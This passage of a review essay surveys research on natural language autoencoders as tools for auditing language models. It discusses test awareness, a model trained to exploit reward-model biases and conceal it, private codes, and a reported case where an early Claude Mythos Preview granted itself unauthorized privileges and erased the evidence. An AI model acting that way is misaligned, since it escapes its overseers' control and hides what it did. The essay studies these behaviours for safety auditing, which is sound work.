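where α sets the strength. At strengths of 0.5 or more, which means adding a vector at least half as long as the activation itself, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes. One new ending was "a ferocious mouse". But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were barely coherent. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently worked on Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

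The experiment shows that the edit corresponds to a direction that affects the rhyme. The verbalizer's contribution is less clear, since a person could have written two short texts about a rabbit and a mouse and given them to the reconstructor. Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere.

A second edit avoids that last problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random direction, although they hadn't added a request for odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state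 could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition toward some output, because steering would affect all of these in the same way. Šekrst and Geld's weaker reading seems safer, especially because the behavior was sensitive to small changes and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Suspicion of being tested

Companies test whether a model behaves dangerously in simulated situations, but the results are less useful if the model recognizes the simulation. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of them indicated a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own words. The rate was 26% on a popular set of coding problems and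 below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and steering the model toward or away from representations of being tested raised or lowered it. These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but not reading 26% as a probability, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against. Šekrst and Geld object that the same changes would affect a state that represents only how artificial the prompt looks.

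### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

For a more practical test, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of the reward models that score AI answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the common cause of these behaviors.

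The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Without natural language autoencoders it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few learned components that people then have to name. The descriptions mainly helped the auditor connect a known habit to the idea of reward-model bias, and didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. When the auditor could search only the corpus with the planted documents, a plain search worked well and the descriptions didn't improve on it.

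This result is not clear evidence of faithfulness, because the verbalizer could have mentioned reward-model bias from its own training and not because the activation contained it. The researchers trained the autoencoder on generic text, but they made both halves from the misbehaving model, which had already learned about the fictitious study. Autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model didn't produce terms related to reward models, so the activation does seem to matter, which partly counts against this explanation. The source of the information makes little difference to an auditor who only wants a lead.

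### Confabulation and the advice to readers

The most important limitation is confabulation, where descriptions contain invented details. One description of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports accuracy figures for Opus 4.6 from the original study's data. Claims about the general theme of a text were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about a named person or thing and 24% for claims about other details. Most of the false claims were still related to the topic.

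Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether true claims helped the reconstructor more than false ones. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The average difference suggests that training should gradually remove false claims, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the original study, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that it rose on three open models.

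Repetition was a more useful sign, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading for recurring themes, distrusting single details, and confirming anything important by another method.

This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether repetition is also a sign of reliability in claims about what the model is planning or suspecting, which are the ones auditors care about. It may not be, because a verbalizer could make the same mistake at every token.

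Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe other limits. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may produce inferences that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words. Each autoencoder covers only one layer and doesn't show how the model computed that layer's activations. Finally, the method uses about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens of output, which is roughly the scale at which the researchers consider it impractical.

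### Chalnev's version

Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, described in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. It uses the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and descriptions of 128 tokens, and it also starts with supervised training followed by GRPO. But in the supervised stage, the verbalizer learns to answer questions about activations and to predict the surrounding words, rather than to imitate summaries.

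Chalnev tested whether the descriptions could identify their activations. For each of 1,000 activations, the verbalizer wrote a description, the reconstructor turned it back into a vector, and Chalnev checked which of the 1,000 activations was closest to that vector. It was the right one 95.7% of the time. But picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and Chalnev says the result mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. In one example, the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description had Sarah giving away marbles. A description like that can get every name and object wrong and still produce a vector closer to its own activation than to the other 999.

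Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activation to answer one question. A language model had to answer the same question from the description.

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
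| Which language is it in? (two options) | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5%. In a separate test on sums with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the descriptions never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts. The verbalizer mostly wrote common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, whatever the sum was.

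## Whether descriptions that allow reconstruction are true

Chalnev's description of Sarah giving away marbles led back to the right activation, even though the text was about Alice and apples. An argument by Šekrst and Geld explains how this can happen. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. A description can bring the two close together by identifying the activation, without saying correctly what the activation does in the model.
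3. If a false statement about what the activation does leaves the reconstruction as close as a true one would, both get the same score.
4. Therefore, a good score doesn't show that such statements are true.

Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Replacing the rest with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

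Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it probably would not have done if the explanation had been wrong.

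The argument seems right, but it only shows that the score can be misleading. A test that sometimes passes false statements may still be right most of the time, so experiments are needed to measure how closely the score follows the truth.

### The steering and corroboration evidence

The steering experiments seem to count against the argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and steered with the difference, Opus 4.6 gave more odd answers, so the words about the reward evidently affected the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such words raise the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not they are true. The evidence came from the model's answers, which are not used to calculate the score.

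They reply similarly to the experiment that deleted one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, deleting false claims related to the text hurt it less, and deleting unrelated false claims hurt it least. A measure of closeness would produce the same order. Also, every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

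Other methods, such as a search of the training data, supported the case studies. Šekrst and Geld object that auditors lack such support where they most need it, because nobody knows the truth about a hidden goal in a real model. This worry is fair but slightly overstated, since the malformed training examples were also a hidden cause of strange behavior in a real model, and the researchers found them by following up on the descriptions.

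### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a preprint by a single author, measures how much the score depends on individual claims. The audit uses an autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. It has three steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation, and the reconstructor's output gives the description a score.
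2. A language model replaces one specific claim with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the text alone.
3. The reconstructor processes the edited text, which gives a new score.

A description of an unrelated activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a set threshold. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but very few of the 1,517 claims tested were grounded.

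| Required fall in the score | Grounded claims |
|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% |

At the middle threshold, only about 32 claims made a difference. The result depends on careful editing. Dingeto tried another language model as an editor, but it often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of grounded claims look about seven times larger.

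Larger changes to the descriptions show where the high score comes from.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Blank out function words such as "the" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Blank out content words | 0.04 |

The score depends on a description's general meaning, so one that gets a detail wrong can apparently still score well if its overall topic is right.

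### Why 2% is a lower bound

These figures don't mean that 98% of the claims were false. A claim can be true and still make no difference to the reconstruction.

The test also misses some grounded claims. In a control with topics the activation was known to encode, the method recovered the topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the real share of grounded claims would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. That correction is very rough, because topics and details may behave differently. Repetition could also hide grounded claims. If a description mentions a rabbit three times, changing one mention leaves two others for the reconstructor to use.

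The activation may also lack the details. Dingeto trained linear probes to read facts from single activations. After a correction for guessing, the probes recovered about 6% of specific facts and 18% of general topics. Dingeto also used the model's output layer to rank possible answers for 316 false claims whose true answer was a single token. The true answer was among the top 50 0.6% of the time at the layer that the autoencoder reads, and 10.1% of the time at a much later layer.

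So the verbalizer often lacked the information to get the detail right, and leaving it out would have been more accurate. Training barely encourages this, since a wrong detail that doesn't change the reconstruction has no downside except the space it takes up. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but the audit afterwards found 2.5% and 2.0% of claims grounded, no real change from 2.1%.

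### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, tested a warm start that used false statements. They had Claude write statements that were related to each text but untrue, instead of the usual summaries. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The rest of the training was the same as for an ordinary autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B.

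| Measure | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

To measure plausibility, the researchers generated descriptions for 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and compared them with the text. It scored each claim from 0 to 1, with generous partial credit, and skipped claims it couldn't check. The researchers say "plausible" instead of "true" because a claim that is wrong about the text could conceivably be right about the model's computation.

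The two autoencoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, although one makes plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. This is probably the clearest experimental support for Šekrst and Geld's view. Joint training also made the ordinary autoencoder's descriptions less accurate while improving its reconstructions. But even the better autoencoder's descriptions were mostly false, and the other's were almost entirely false.

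One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, even when everything else was invented. Another autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.67 when trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's ordinary summaries, which deals with the end of the text. The false statements may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

Training did remove useless material. In a separate run, the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same in every description uses some of them without helping reconstruction. A false statement can still be worth keeping if it varies with the activation, because it can then help reconstruction.

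The researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so they say that the results cast doubt on these autoencoders if the same results hold at a larger scale. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, even though their FVE was only 0.61.

### A true description against a near copy

Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which is matching a description to the activation it belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a false one. Training rewards identification, but a person who monitors a model needs discrimination.

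The experiment uses the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B model as it processes logged ChatGPT conversations, with the reconstructor in place of the human monitor. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector and picks the candidate whose vector is closest to the real activation. This test is easier to pass than one with a human monitor, who never sees the activation and didn't train with the verbalizer.

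The right description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. In the other task, the alternative was a copy of the right description in which a language model had changed one claim and almost nothing else. In one case it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result could be chance.

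The size of the effects explains the contrast. The table shows how much each change increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation.

| Replacement for the original description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Same claims in slightly different words | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

On average, then, a harmless change of wording disturbed the reconstruction far more than a false claim did.

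The main weakness is that Denamganaï assumes the verbalizer's original description is true. If a claim was already false before it was changed, both versions are false, and the reconstructor should choose the original about 50% of the time. If a fifth of the claims were true before they were changed, and the reconstructor always recognized those and guessed on the rest, it would choose the original 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is almost exactly the observed rate. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the reconstructor hardly responds to truth, though the monitor gets little help in either case.

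The false claims were also only about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Denamganaï didn't test claims about the model's plans or intentions.

Private codes probably don't explain this failure. Paraphrasing the descriptions with another model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's description did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. A few paraphrases damaged the reconstruction much more, though, and reading them didn't reveal why.

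### Private codes in invented stories

With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what an activation contains, so a false claim that affects the reconstruction is hard to interpret. Dingeto therefore trained small models on invented stories with five details each: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The autoencoder reads an activation from after the first three details, before the model has reached the activity or the ending, so the activation can't contain either of them.

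One description scored 0.94 with only the name right.

| Detail | In the story | In the description | Fall in the score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. The most revealing false word is "paint". The activation doesn't determine the activity, so "paint" can't be a report of it and must have given the reconstructor other information about the activation. The description always names one of eight activities, so the choice of activity can carry up to 3 bits of such information.

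Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never received the verbalizer's descriptions. With this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the details that carried a code. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to a worse reconstructor. EVAL-X uses the same principle to expose codes in selected pixels.

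It's unclear how much this applies to large models. The stories have a tiny vocabulary, and a description must fill all five slots, which makes a code easy to establish. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its score when synonyms replaced the words in its descriptions, which is evidence against a code in the exact wording. But with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, 48% of the verbalizer's words were grounded and only 6% were true.

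### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the verbalizer. The method, RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers that read the model's activations during training and predict chosen facts, such as the place in the story. The target model and the classifiers together minimize

language-modeling loss + w · classifiers' loss

where w is a weight. This gives the model a reason to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. The classifiers read the activation directly, so there is no text in which a code could develop.

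Training the model's activations to resemble their own reconstructions is a more obvious idea, but it backfired. Whatever the reconstruction left out counted as an error, so training removed it from the model.

In the story experiments, RECAP made the chosen facts fully readable and raised the language-modeling loss by only 0.001 nats. Descriptions from new autoencoders then gave these facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs. The descriptions still contained invented activities and endings. In one test, 706 of 800 claims about these were false, although the reconstruction no longer depended on those claims.

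The results for Pythia-160M were more mixed. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared earlier in the text. In the last two rows of the table, a newly trained probe checks the description's claims against the activation. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
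|---|---|---|
| Stated words that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe's score | 0.823 | 0.965 |
| Probe's score against chosen lies | 0.508 | 0.952 |

For the last row, an adversary replaced true words with false ones, always choosing the lie with the highest reconstruction score. These lies avoided about 87% of the penalty for a random lie, so the score is nearly useless against someone trying to game it. With RECAP, the probe still caught most of the lies.

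More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still false, so the probe is the reliable part, and the verbalizer mostly supplies claims for it to check. RECAP also protects only words chosen in advance, and for other words the probe did no better with RECAP than without it. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. RECAP also doesn't show that the model uses the facts it stores.

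The most serious limit seems to be that someone must choose the facts in advance. A developer can label which words a text contains, but people want descriptions mainly for things nobody can label, such as the moments when a model suspects a test or pursues a hidden goal.

### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

Other experiments show that the descriptions can reveal specific, true information. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They gave the same text to three versions of a model, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The text contained none of these words.

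The descriptions named the model's own secret at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. The input was identical, so the difference must have come from the activations. The autoencoders were trained on the original models, not on the versions with secrets. This is strong evidence that a verbalizer does not only guess from the surrounding text.

This is consistent with the finding that most specific claims are ungrounded. The secret word matters to everything such a model writes, so it probably takes up a large part of the activation, whereas a date or a name from a web page may take up very little.

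Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give a description that mentions "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted word. Association with the added word doesn't explain this, because the combination still produced the expected word 77% to 82% of the time in cases where the added word's activation never did so by itself.

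They also subtracted an original model's activations from those of its secret-keeping version and described the difference. Further training, with a bonus for naming the secret, raised the share of descriptions that named it from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Both results are for secrets that weren't part of the training.

The method did less well on a broader problem. Three models had learned to give bad advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports, and an AI agent had to work out what their training had changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers averaged 2.67 with the autoencoders, compared with 3.55 with the best existing method and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions tended to begin with a label such as "blog-style article" and mention the important topic only in passing, which misled the agent.

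### Finding the useful positions

Describing every token takes a lot of compute, so Torrielli and colleagues also looked for which positions are worth describing. They generated 4.7 million descriptions and used a language model to judge whether each one was about the threat under investigation, such as an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. On one dataset, descriptions were about the threat 13 to 66 times more often at positions inside the hidden instruction than at positions outside it.

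Choosing which positions to describe with a simple classifier that used only position and chat structure usually worked better than choosing them from measurements of the model's computation. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions gave 95.8% of the success rate from describing all of them. At 130 tokens per description, that reduces the output for a 10,000-token transcript from 1.3 million tokens to 65,000.

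These figures measure only whether descriptions are relevant, and a description can be about an attack but wrong about whether the model is following it. In the fourth dataset, the prompt included an instruction to protect an access code, and even descriptions of models that nobody had attacked counted as relevant.

### Rewarding accurate claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, co-authored by Dan Mossing, who also worked on the original autoencoders, tests the method on tasks that resemble real audits. In one, Qwen3-8B had to predict a blog author's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It nearly always did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had but couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which suggests that stronger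 models would need harder tests.

To reduce false claims, the researchers added a short final phase of training. For 50 steps, Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and several possible continuations, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9. The reward increased by

β · (s − 5) / 4

where β sets the weight. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other results didn't get much worse. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by becoming vague. It described a notice about Korean classes at Cornell as an academic event, probably at a university.

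This is an improvement, but only for claims that the judge can check. The judge is told not to add or subtract points for claims about the model's inner state, so the claims that most concern Šekrst and Geld get no direct correction.

One test comes closer to those claims. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and a judge used the descriptions to decide whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers could check the judge's decision by removing the hint and asking again. Scores rose early in training, but longer training and changes to the method didn't raise them further. The paper suggests that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. It cites work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who found that these autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt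 would change the model's behavior.

With training beyond the first 100 steps, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a math answer, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The paper suggests that training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction, and it calls for objectives that better fit the practical tasks.

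### Testing a claim about a motive

Anthropic already uses the method in audits where motives matter. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself unauthorized privileges and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows the removal but doesn't establish the motive.

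Šekrst and Geld propose listing such claims separately from claims about the text and marking them as hypotheses until someone tests them. A tester would edit the claim, for example from "to avoid detection" to "to keep the folder tidy", and compare the two reconstructions. If they are the same, the score is not evidence for or against the claim. If they differ, the tester can steer the model with the difference and check whether its behavior changes as expected if the claim were true.

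This test would take little extra work, since the reconstructor already exists. But Šekrst and Geld's objection to the earlier steering experiments applies here too. The model might respond to the added direction as it would to an instruction to be tidy, whatever its original motive was. A better test would look for effects that the edit doesn't mention, such as whether the model still deletes files when they contain no evidence against it.

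They also want auditors to report how often the checkable claims are wrong, and to treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about motives. Reporting the rate is sensible, but treating it as a minimum isn't justified, because a claim that is harder to check isn't necessarily more likely to be false. If a motive takes up as much of an activation as a secret word seems to, the descriptions might be more reliable about motives than about names and dates.
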